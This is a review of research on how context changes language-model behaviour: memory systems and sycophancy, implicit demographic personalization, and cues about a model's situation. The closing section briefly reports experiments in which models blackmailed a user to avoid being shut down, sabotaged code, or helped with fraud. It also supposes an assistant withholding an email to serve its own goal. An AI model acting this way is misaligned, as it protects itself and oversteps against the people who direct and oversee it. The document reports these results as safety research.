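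Moving a model's activations back towards the default does not always restore its behaviour. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations towards the assistant end of the axis after a coding session. Its projection on the axis recovered, but its answers scored slightly lower than before. Pushing at more layers might have worked, since they pushed at only one and Lu and colleagues had needed several for capping to work.

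Recent conversation content explains more of these results than either attention decay or trained defaults alone. Attention decay probably still contributes, but the direct evidence for it comes from models of the LLaMA 2 generation. The experiments on Paul, the student personas and the coding sessions measured behaviour but not attention to the system prompt, so they cannot show how much decay contributes in newer models.

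## Memory carried over from earlier conversations

A new conversation starts without the history of earlier ones, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all add memories saved from those conversations. A remark made in March can therefore affect an answer in October, when the user may have forgotten it.

Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, describe how a typical memory system works. It extracts notes from past conversations, stores them, retrieves the ones that seem related to a new request, and inserts those into the context. If D is the past conversations, M the stored notes, q the new request, R the retrieved notes and y the answer, then:

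M = Extract(D)

R = Retrieve(q, M)

y = Generate(q, R)

The last step uses R but not D, so the model can't check the notes against the conversations they came from.

Each step can go wrong. Suppose a founder told an assistant that her business plan was ready for investors, and the assistant replied that her sales forecast was unrealistic. Extraction might keep "User believes her plan is ready for investors" and drop the objection. The note might stay in storage after she has changed her mind. Retrieval might miss it when she asks for a review, or supply it when she asks about her sister's plan. Once the note is in the context, the model might treat her opinion as evidence that the plan is good.

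Xiang and colleagues examined four existing memory benchmarks and found that in 47% to 66% of cases, depending on the benchmark, the system failed to retrieve the evidence it needed and then answered wrongly.

Some products may not select memories by topic. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted by users suggest ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of every conversation. A note about the founder's plan would then be in the context even when she asked for a soup recipe. Extracted prompts are uncertain evidence, and providers can change these designs at any time.

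### What ChatGPT saves

A product can also use information about a user from outside past conversations. Gemini, for example, can use a person's web search history as context, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

OpenAI lets users review, change and delete ChatGPT's memories. Users can tell ChatGPT to remember something, but it may also save useful details "without you needing to ask", according to OpenAI's documentation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how often each happens, using records from 80 regular users in the United States and Europe. The users had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it to the researchers. The records contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

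Users had explicitly asked for only 84 of these memories, and ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests phrased another way. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) analysed a larger set of 7,051 memory updates and found that 95.4% were created automatically.

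Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o label the content of each memory, and it labelled 52% as containing psychological information. This category is broad, including both a note that a user sometimes felt lonely and a note that somebody had not known what a Gantt chart was. Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, and 14% recorded emotions.

OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. GPT-4o placed 7% of the memories, about 144, in the categories that European law protects most strictly. Even if all 84 requested memories were among them, users had not requested the other 60 or so. That number is rough, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels for personal data only 74% of the time.

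Most memories reflected what users had written. Dash and colleagues report that 84% were directly grounded in users' text, but they measured this by counting words that also appear in the user's history, and a false memory can consist entirely of such words. GPT-4o's ratings of how well the conversations supported each memory are a better measure. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories were probably rated too low, since GPT-4o did not have access to files users had uploaded.

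Weakly supported memories can look harmless. When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", though the user might have been choosing music for someone else. In a later conversation, the note would look like something the user had said.

### Personal advice with two weeks of context

An accurate memory can still make an answer worse. Jain and colleagues asked 38 American students to use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks as they would any other chatbot. The students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models as context and tested the models for two kinds of sycophancy.

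Agreement sycophancy means being too ready to approve of the user. The test used ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster had. An answer counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o rated the answers, and its ratings matched the majority of three human annotators about 82% of the time.

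The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The last two columns show the change from the first, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Full conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
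| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. However, the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and the full conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Their experiment can't separate the two, because it had no condition with the instruction alone.

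Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user. The researchers also tried synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, which were about as long as the students' own but contained no personal details. These raised sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama, so for these models much of the effect of real conversations may come from having any earlier text. The result for Llama is the least reliable because the model produced gibberish with 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones, and the researchers had to exclude those cases.

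Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject from the user's point of view, without necessarily praising the user. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained a possible government policy on each of ten political topics, with and without access to the student's conversations. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation was to their own views.

Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average, but it did when a model could work out the student's politics. The students also rated the models' guesses about their views from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model made no guess. Each extra point of accuracy raised the explanation's closeness to the student's views by 0.20 points for Claude and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. A very accurate guess, compared with none, corresponds to a rise of about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

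Apparently, a model can approve of a user without any information about them but needs such information to adopt their politics. Jain and colleagues did not test memory profiles on the political questions, and they could not test the memory features of commercial products because companies do not offer them through their APIs.

### Corrections that extraction leaves out

A user's mistaken belief is harder for a memory system to handle than a taste in music, because the original conversation may also contain a correction. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) introduces MIST, a benchmark of such beliefs built from 398 multiple-choice questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas. For each question or dilemma, it includes a generated conversation in which a user expresses a misconception that would lead to a particular wrong answer.

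The model then answered the question with no history, with the full conversation before it, or with notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation. The systems were Mem0, MemOS and Zep. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model had answered correctly without history but now answered with the user's wrong option:

sycophancy rate = switches to the user's wrong option / questions first answered correctly

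The results for GPT-5.2 were:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(Repeating the questions with no history gives about 1% on both, because the model sometimes changes its answer by chance.)

All five models tested were more sycophantic with memory systems than with the full conversation. On moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate was 1.6% with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect on scientific questions was small by comparison. Models may defer more readily on moral questions because a user's moral rule resembles a preference to respect, although the dilemmas came from a dataset that left out controversial rules.

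The assistant's reply in the original conversation affected some memory systems more than others. When the assistant challenged the misconception instead of supporting it, Zep's rate on moral dilemmas fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but Mem0's fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0 mainly extracts what the user says, so it probably never recorded the assistant's objection. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%.

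Bensal and colleagues identify extraction as the main cause of the problem. Part of their evidence comes from swapping the content of the memory and the prompt around it. On moral dilemmas, the rates were:

| Content | Minimal prompt | Memory system's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

With either prompt, extracted notes produced more sycophancy than the full conversation, but the prompt also had an effect. Presenting the full conversation as a set of memories raised the rate from 12.6% to 21.4%. Some of the harm therefore comes from how the harness inserts a memory, which fits the suspicion about the personalisation prompt in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

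When the researchers replaced the extracted notes with summaries of various lengths, sycophancy was lower at every length. It did not rise consistently as the summaries got shorter, so shortening the conversation was not in itself the problem. A short summary can include the assistant's correction, which a list of things the user said usually leaves out.

### PersistBench and its controls

PersistBench skips extraction. In each of its 500 tests, Pulipaka and colleagues put 4 to 16 invented memories directly in the system prompt and asked the model a question. In 200 tests, the question calls for a neutral answer, but a memory records a related belief or part of the user's identity. Another 200 test for leakage, where a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life affects the answer. In the last 100, a good answer requires using a memory.

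A model failed a sycophancy or leakage test if a judge model flagged any of its three answers. The median failure rate across 18 models was about 97% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. The table shows five of the models and adds a column for sycophancy in a single answer. The last column is the share of tests in which the model did not fully use a helpful memory.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Sycophancy, one answer | Helpful memory not fully used |
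|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 59.0% | 36.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 88.0% | 69.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 87.5% | 76.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4 | 86.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 5.0% |

These figures don't measure how often memory spoils an ordinary answer, because Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. Counting the worst of three answers raises the rates further. If GPT-5.2 had a 36% chance of failing on every question, it would fail at least once in three tries on about 74% of them (1 − 0.64³). The actual figure was 59%, so its failures were concentrated in particular questions.

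A model might give these answers even without memories. To check, the researchers removed the memories from the sycophancy tests and retested five of the models. The average failure rate fell to about 30%, which is good evidence that the memories caused most of the failures.

The remaining 30% is hard to interpret because the judge saw the user's memories in both conditions, while the model received them in only one. Suppose a memory records that the user thinks remote work makes people lazy. A model without that memory might still mention, among other points, that some employees get less done at home. A judge who has read the memory could mistake this for an attempt to please the user. Some of the 30% may be coincidence of this kind, and some may be ordinary agreeableness. Since the same judge was used for both conditions, a change of judge can't explain the drop.

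In another control, the researchers gave models memories taken at random from other tests. Sycophancy failure rates fell from between 59% and 100% to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model. The comparison is somewhat rough, because the new rates come from a sample of 50 tests and the original rates apparently come from all 200. It still shows that the content of the memories mattered, because the models had just as much reason to personalise their answers as before.

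On a sample of 50 answers to the sycophancy tests, the judge's verdicts on which answers failed matched a human annotator's 78% of the time. Its ranking of the models was similar to the ranking people gave, so the order in the table is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Five days of advice from a personalised model

The benchmarks measure answers, but a worse answer doesn't necessarily affect the person who reads it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Google DeepMind researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots and had them talk to it about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One chatbot started afresh every day. Another received summaries of the earlier sessions, and the third received a profile based on a long survey that all participants had filled in beforehand. The analysis covers the 992 people who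 completed all five days.

Participants noticed the personalisation. They rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them considerably better than the control did. Yet on most outcomes it made no detectable difference:

- People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but by the same amount in every group. Average closeness was 4.16 for the control, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile.
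- In a task where the chatbot suggested unusual uses for a household object, the personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group.
- They did not report sharing more intimate information, or regretting it more.
- They found the chatbot no more useful, competent or creepy.

The researchers planned the trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Its results agree with those of an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which memory had no effect on people's social or emotional health. Kirk and colleagues did find that personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool.

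Akbulut and colleagues also found some differences in analyses that they had not preregistered or corrected for multiple comparisons, so these findings need repeating before anyone relies on them. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with the memory chatbot, although the average over the five days was not significantly higher than in the control group. People who had used the memory chatbot also accepted more of the plausible suggestions in the household task.

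One early difference can't have come from memory. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot which seems to know too much too soon may put people off, but the memory chatbot had no memories on the first day. It did have the same instructions on personalising its answers as the survey chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that the difference in system prompts between the personalised and control groups may explain the result.

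The trial doesn't contradict the benchmarks, because it did not measure whether the advice was sycophantic. The researchers had also told every chatbot not to intensify the emotions in a conversation, after seeing this happen in a pilot. And five days of assigned topics may be too short to show the effects of years of accumulated memories.

### When a memory should count

People want memory because it saves them from repeating themselves, and a model that ignores it can give useless advice, such as a beef recipe for a user who has said she is vegetarian. In PersistBench, Claude Opus 4.5 made full use of helpful memories in 98% of tests, compared with 47% for GPT-4o.

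Memories can also correct a model's mistakes. Bensal and colleagues tested conversations in which the user was right, using questions that the model had answered incorrectly without history. With notes from the memory systems, it gave the correct answer to 38% to 43% of the science questions and about 87% of the moral dilemmas. The figure for moral dilemmas probably rests on very few questions, since GPT-5.2 already answered about 95% of the dilemmas correctly. The model seems to follow what the user believed, whether or not it is true.

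Whether a memory should affect an answer depends on its role in the task. Xiang and colleagues divide their benchmark accordingly:

| Task | What the model should do with the memory |
|---|---|
| Judging an objective fact | Not treat a belief or preference as evidence |
| Working for a different purpose or audience | Check that the preference still applies |
| Weighing a preference against verified evidence | Follow the evidence |
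| Using a preference that has changed | Follow the current version |
| Giving personal recommendations | Use the memory |

A saved memory that a user prefers concise writing should shape replies to her, but it should not shorten a team report that has detailed requirements. Because the same memory can help with one request and harm another, no system can sort memories into good and bad when it saves them.

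### Filtering, fuller records and warnings

An obvious remedy is to insert only relevant memories. Pulipaka and colleagues scored how similar each memory was in meaning to the question, and left out those that scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so the filter worked mostly by removing memory altogether.

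When a language model chose the memories, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. Sycophancy hardly changed, possibly because the memories that cause it are about the same subject as the question. A user's belief about vaccines is relevant to a question about vaccines, so a filter for relevance will keep it.

Keeping a fuller record addresses a different problem, the loss of the assistant's side of the conversation. Bensal and colleagues tried two ways to retain it, along with a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. They also tested whether the model could still recall facts under each method, using 1,986 multiple-choice questions about very long conversations.

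| Method | Sycophancy on moral dilemmas | Sycophancy on science | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Mem0 with a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Mem0 including the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best on every measure, but they had no way to update old information, so contradictions would build up over months of use. The researchers had to label the assistant's messages as the user's in order to include them, and Mem0 then tended to record the misconception and its correction as one confused opinion held by the user. The researchers recommend a version that tracks who said what.

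Saving whole conversations requires no extraction, and in MIST it led to less sycophancy on moral dilemmas than any of these methods. It may not work for every model. When Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the full earlier dialogue before objective questions, its accuracy fell from 49.1% to 30.6% and its sycophancy rate rose from 27.4% to 44.7%. Whole conversations also fill the context quickly and reintroduce the model's earlier mistakes along with the user's.

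A written rule about when to ignore memories can help, but its wording matters. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such rules on five models. An instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary reduced both leakage and sycophancy, but it also suppressed useful personalisation. The best compromise was a prompt that a program had rewritten repeatedly based on the models' failures. It instructed the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Because the program used examples from the same benchmark, the prompt may work less well on other questions.

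Users have some control over what enters the memory. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword messages to reveal less, for instance by changing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a question about strategies for quitting cannabis. They report that over 94% of the reworded messages prevented a memory system from linking the sensitive detail to the user. But the rewording also removes the sign that the question is about the user, so the model answering it may leave out advice that would have helped.

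## What models infer about the user from unstated cues

A model can adapt to a user even when the product has saved no information about them. A name, a dialect or a remark about miso soup may change its answer, and the user may not realise that the detail revealed anything about them. Researchers call this implicit personalization.

### Changing only the cue

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers write matched prompts, which make the same request and differ only in the cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, give this pair:

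- "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days."
- "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days."

Suppose two users describe the same symptoms and ask whether to see a doctor, but only the second writes in African American English. If a model says yes more often to one version across thousands of such pairs, the wording caused the difference.

Tonneau and colleagues also tested three cues that leave the request unchanged: a note with the user's first name, a note stating the user's race and gender, and an earlier conversation written by a Black or White American. Using 14.8 million prompts, they asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models for health, salary and legal advice in cases where the right answer doesn't depend on race or gender.

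Different cues for the same group had different effects. The researchers recorded how much each cue changed the answer to each request, then correlated those changes between cues. The changes from two lists of names associated with Black Americans correlated at about 0.99, although the lists hardly overlapped. The changes from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49. Names associated with White Americans changed the answers in nearly the same way as names associated with Black Americans, so much of the names' effect may come from including any name.

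The choice of cue can reverse a study's conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers when one cue was used, and White users did when another was used. A test with a single racial cue would have contradicted the result from the majority of cues about a third of the time.

The researchers also asked the models to guess each user's race. When a note said the user was Black, GPT-5.2 guessed correctly 99.3% of the time. It guessed Black for 9.7% of the requests in African American English, 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a name, and under 2% of those with an earlier conversation. OLMo 2 never guessed Black from dialect, yet its answers to the two versions differed by 4% to 8%, the largest dialect effect of any model. A cue can therefore change a model's answers even when the model's guesses give no sign that it inferred the user's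 race.

### Dialect and medical writing style

Earlier research on dialect found more serious effects. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), models matched speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs than speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English. Larger models showed the same prejudice. Training on human feedback made models less openly racist but did not remove the effect of dialect. These results are historical, since all the models date from 2024 or before.

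*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to tweets and finds that the bias is stronger when a model compares two versions of a tweet directly than when it rates each on its own. A hiring tool that ranks applicants against each other might therefore be more affected by dialect than one that scores them separately.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to medical cases when the patient's gender, the writing style or the format changes. When the clinical content stayed the same, changes in gender and style altered the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. Some format changes can hide or understate symptoms, so giving a different answer in those cases isn't necessarily a mistake.

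*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) uses physicians as the standard for judging models. On one task, with gender removed from the cases, physicians were right 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 81.8% and a DeepSeek model 49.7%. A low score on edited cases doesn't show that the edit reduced accuracy, because the model may have been just as inaccurate on the original cases.

Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's style had small effects on health advice. They scored each prompt by the American school grade needed to read it. With each extra grade, the chance that the model would recommend care fell by 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 0.5 points for GPT-5.2.

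### Reading a model's guess about the user

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, looked inside three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) for inferences about the user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. After an introduction, a simulated user asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Depending on the conversation, the topics were either neutral, such as bread, or matched a stereotype of one group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

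The researchers trained linear probes to detect what the model had inferred about the user's group, using activations from introductions that either stated the group or gave no information. At several points in each conversation, they temporarily added a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and applied the probe to the resulting activations.

After conversations containing stereotypes about Asian people, the probe labelled the user Asian 98.8% of the time on Gemma, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. On Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. These readings don't establish that the model held a belief about the user. A probe that learned from the word "Asian" might respond to talk of miso soup because the two produce similar activations. On Gemma, the probe's readings also became more random during neutral conversations.

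The models' answers are better evidence that the guesses matter. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. Yet when users asked directly what their race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time, so asking a model is a poor way to find out what it has inferred.

Stating an identity makes a model less likely to infer a different one from stereotypes, but doesn't always prevent it. If a user says he is a man and then talks about clothing design, a model should still treat him as a man. For several groups, including White and non-binary users, Gemma's probe picked the group suggested by the stereotype 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39% of the time. Llama was less affected, but its probe still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma's answers to indirect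 questions also mentioned the wrong gender more often.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the model's guess by pushing its activations in the direction of the probe's weights for the user's stated group. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used a similar method for conflicting instructions. After the push, the stated group was the model's most probable continuation at the end of more than 77% of conversations, and for many groups this was true of every conversation. When the push was too strong, the model answered with only the group's name.

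The correction worked much less well when users had not stated an identity. Pushing the activations towards "no information" made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions. For now, the method mainly protects users who have already disclosed the relevant characteristic.

### Film recommendations under nine kinds of cue

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) compared changes inside models with changes in their film recommendations. GPT-4o wrote pairs of five-turn conversations on the same topics, one with neutral remarks and the other with cues associated with one of nine groups (three racial, two gender and four age). Every conversation ended with the same request for five films. Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered 50 pairs for each group.

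The researchers measured how far the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and had GPT-4o label whether each film was associated with the group. Recommendations shifted significantly in 31 of the 45 combinations of model and group. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users had no significant effect on any. Perhaps the models assume a White user by default, so their ordinary recommendations already suit one. Two of the models that Tonneau and colleagues tested guessed that the user was White for nearly all requests without such cues.

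The measure of internal change was:

signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

A is the model's activations at the end of the request, in the layers where the cue has its effect, and the bars denote the length of a vector. For cues that strongly affected recommendations, larger signals tended to accompany larger shifts, with correlations of up to 0.87. For White cues, the correlation with the change in plots was never above 0.34.

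Yan and colleagues calculated the correlation between internal change and behaviour separately for each of the 45 combinations. This correlation tended to be higher in combinations with larger shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.54. That figure is easy to misread as the correlation between internal change and behaviour itself.

When two kinds of cue appeared together, recommendations shifted 28% to 38% less than the sum of the cues' separate effects. For example, if a race cue alone caused a shift of 0.30 and a gender cue alone caused 0.20, the two together would cause a shift of 0.31 to 0.36 instead of 0.50. The cues combined more simply inside the network, where the change for a conversation with both cues was roughly a weighted sum of the changes for each cue alone. For race and gender on Llama-3-8B, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, while exact addition would give weights of 1.

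The researchers also tried to remove one cue's influence while the model wrote its answer:

new h = h − α(h·v)v

Here h is the activations and v is the average direction of the change the cue causes, scaled to length 1. On Qwen3-8B, the strongest setting (α = 5) reduced the share of race-associated films by 12.8 percentage points in conversations with race and age cues, while a random direction hardly changed it. This setting does more than remove the signal. If h·v is 2, subtracting five times that amount leaves −8, which is well past neutral.

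It also often failed to isolate one cue. Films associated with the targeted characteristic became significantly less common in seven of 18 tests, and only three of those seven left the other characteristic unaffected. Telling a model to ignore demographics usually had even less effect, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes moved recommendations slightly in the wrong direction.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations can't show whether a model is responding to a guess about the user or to the subject of the conversation. A model may suggest films about Black culture to someone who mentions Kwanzaa because it has inferred their race, or because the conversation was already about Black culture.

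### What happens in real conversations

Real users rarely write messages full of stereotypes. For *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took about 34,500 conversations with users who had reported their age, gender, ethnicity and other details, and added questions about salary, benefits, law, medicine and politics. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

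Many differences between groups were statistically significant but small. Where recommended salaries differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On yes-or-no questions, no gap exceeded 4.9 percentage points. Individual conversations differed by up to $20,000 in recommended salary and up to 50 percentage points on yes-or-no questions.

The models were also poor at working out who the users were. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, read 7,481 of the conversations and guessed seven characteristics of each user. It did no better than always guessing the most common group, except on gender and English proficiency.

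The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. For Gemma, the average difference in recommended salary between two users was:

| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $170 to $190, while changing the group added $4 to $25. Salary recommendations for two users from the same group on the same topic still differed by nearly $1,500, so broad topic labels miss much of what affects the recommendations. In a dataset with 560 specific opening prompts, a statistical model that combined topics with other features explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Llama tended to recommend higher salaries to users who talked about luxury travel and lower salaries to those who talked about budgets or job hunting.

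Differences in what groups talk about can still put one group at a disadvantage. Younger people talk more about finding work, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Controlling for topic reduced the influence of demographic features by about 15%, so topic explains only part of the small differences between groups.

### Guessing politics and preferences

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, would infer a user's broader politics from a few opinions. They gave it four views, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, that were typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They put these views in either custom instructions or ChatGPT's memory, then asked eight other questions in new chats and compared the answers with those from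 an account with no stated views.

Some of ChatGPT's answers matched the user's implied party. When asked for three ways to improve the world, it suggested church programmes and secure borders to the Republican user with custom instructions, and universal education and action on climate change to the Democratic one. Its answers about the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone.

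The study also measured how much vocabulary the answers shared:

similarity = distinct words in both answers / distinct words in either answer

Similarity here is the share of all the distinct words in two answers that appear in both. It averaged 0.24 between the Republican and Democratic users in both the memory and the custom-instruction versions. The two versions of the Republican user scored 0.23 with each other, so the measure can't separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation. Most questions had just one answer per condition, and the researchers did not repeat those questions unchanged to see how much the answers would vary anyway. The differences in content suggest that ChatGPT adapts to implied politics, but the study is too small to estimate how often.

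Inferring an individual's tastes is more useful, but models are not very good at it. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) created long chat histories for 1,000 fictional users who revealed their preferences in passing, for instance in an email they wanted polished. The OpenAI models tested, up to GPT-5, then had to find the response that suited the user. Some questions offered four options, so random guessing would score 25% on them.

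| What the model had to infer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own preferences | 42.1% |
| Whether a preference was the user's or someone else's | 17.5% |
| Preferences that fit a stereotype of the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral preferences | 41.6% |
| Preferences that go against a stereotype | 33.0% |

The score for telling the user's preferences from other people's has a margin of error of 11.7 points, so it may be no worse than guessing. The weakness is still serious, because people often ask for help with messages somebody else wrote. If a user asks for a translation of a friend's note about loving sushi, the model may recommend sushi to the user.

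The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences suggests that the models rely partly on assumptions about groups. The test design used by Jiang and colleagues may have widened the gap. GPT-5 generated the preferences and checked whether each one pointed towards or away from the user's profile, so the stereotypical ones were by design easy for a model to associate with that user. Extra training raised the score of a model with only 4 billion parameters to 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat.

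### Political words in coding requests

A cue can also affect the quality of work unrelated to the user's tastes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

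According to Botcrawl's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code When Political Triggers Are Present*, the security company CrowdStrike tested the model with more than 30,000 prompts covering 50 coding tasks. Without a political trigger, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The worst triggers raised that rate by 50%, apparently a relative increase, which would mean about 28%. The triggers included "Tibet" and "Uyghur", neither of which should affect how a program handles passwords.

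CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught the model to sabotage code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's suggestion that training the model to follow the party's values may have created an unintended association between these words and bad behaviour. That is plausible, since narrow training can have broad side effects, but CrowdStrike can't confirm it without access to DeepSeek's training process. The result also comes from one model and may not hold for its successors.

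### When adapting is useful and when it is stereotyping

The case for implicit personalization is that people seldom describe themselves to a chatbot. Jiang and colleagues point out that most users treat it as a tool, so it can learn their preferences only from the tasks they bring. Yan and colleagues note that a model may be protecting the user when it notices signs that the user is a child and recommends suitable films. Making the model ignore age cues could remove that protection.

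Neplenbroek and colleagues accept in *Reading Between the Prompts* that adapting to users can help, but argue that it should never be based on stereotypes alone. Users can't correct a guess they don't know about, and people who don't fit the stereotype are harmed most. The researchers want models to tell users what they have inferred and let them decide whether to use it.

Whether a model should use an inferred characteristic depends largely on whether it is relevant to the request. A user's age is relevant to a film recommendation but not to the going rate for a job when the request already gives the person's experience. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu similarly argue that providers should stop personalising answers when people ask for information. A person's own choices are also better evidence of their preferences than the group they belong to. If a user has asked for five vegetarian recipes,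 those requests are good evidence of what she wants to eat, whereas her name is very weak evidence.

A developer can't rely on an instruction to enforce these distinctions. In their study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues told models not to base advice on any characteristic of the user, but the instruction worked only for political questions.

It is also unclear how much a model's unstated inferences about users affect those users. Akbulut and colleagues did not test this in the five-day trial of personalised chatbots, because they instructed the models not to speculate about users beyond the information supplied.

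## Cues about the situation, including signs of being tested

A model can also respond to what the context suggests about its own situation, even when the task and the user stay the same. Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to email a colleague and argue against buying a computer chip. The assistant may be more likely not to send the email if other messages show that the purchase would serve a goal in its system prompt. Its behaviour could also change if it reads a threat to replace it, a note that somebody will check its work, or a hint that the office isn't real.

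In experiments published in 2025, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cites those results and adds four more failures, including sabotaged code and help with fraud. Such demonstrations show that a model can misbehave, but not which part of the scenario caused the misbehaviour.

### Twelve factors in eleven workplaces

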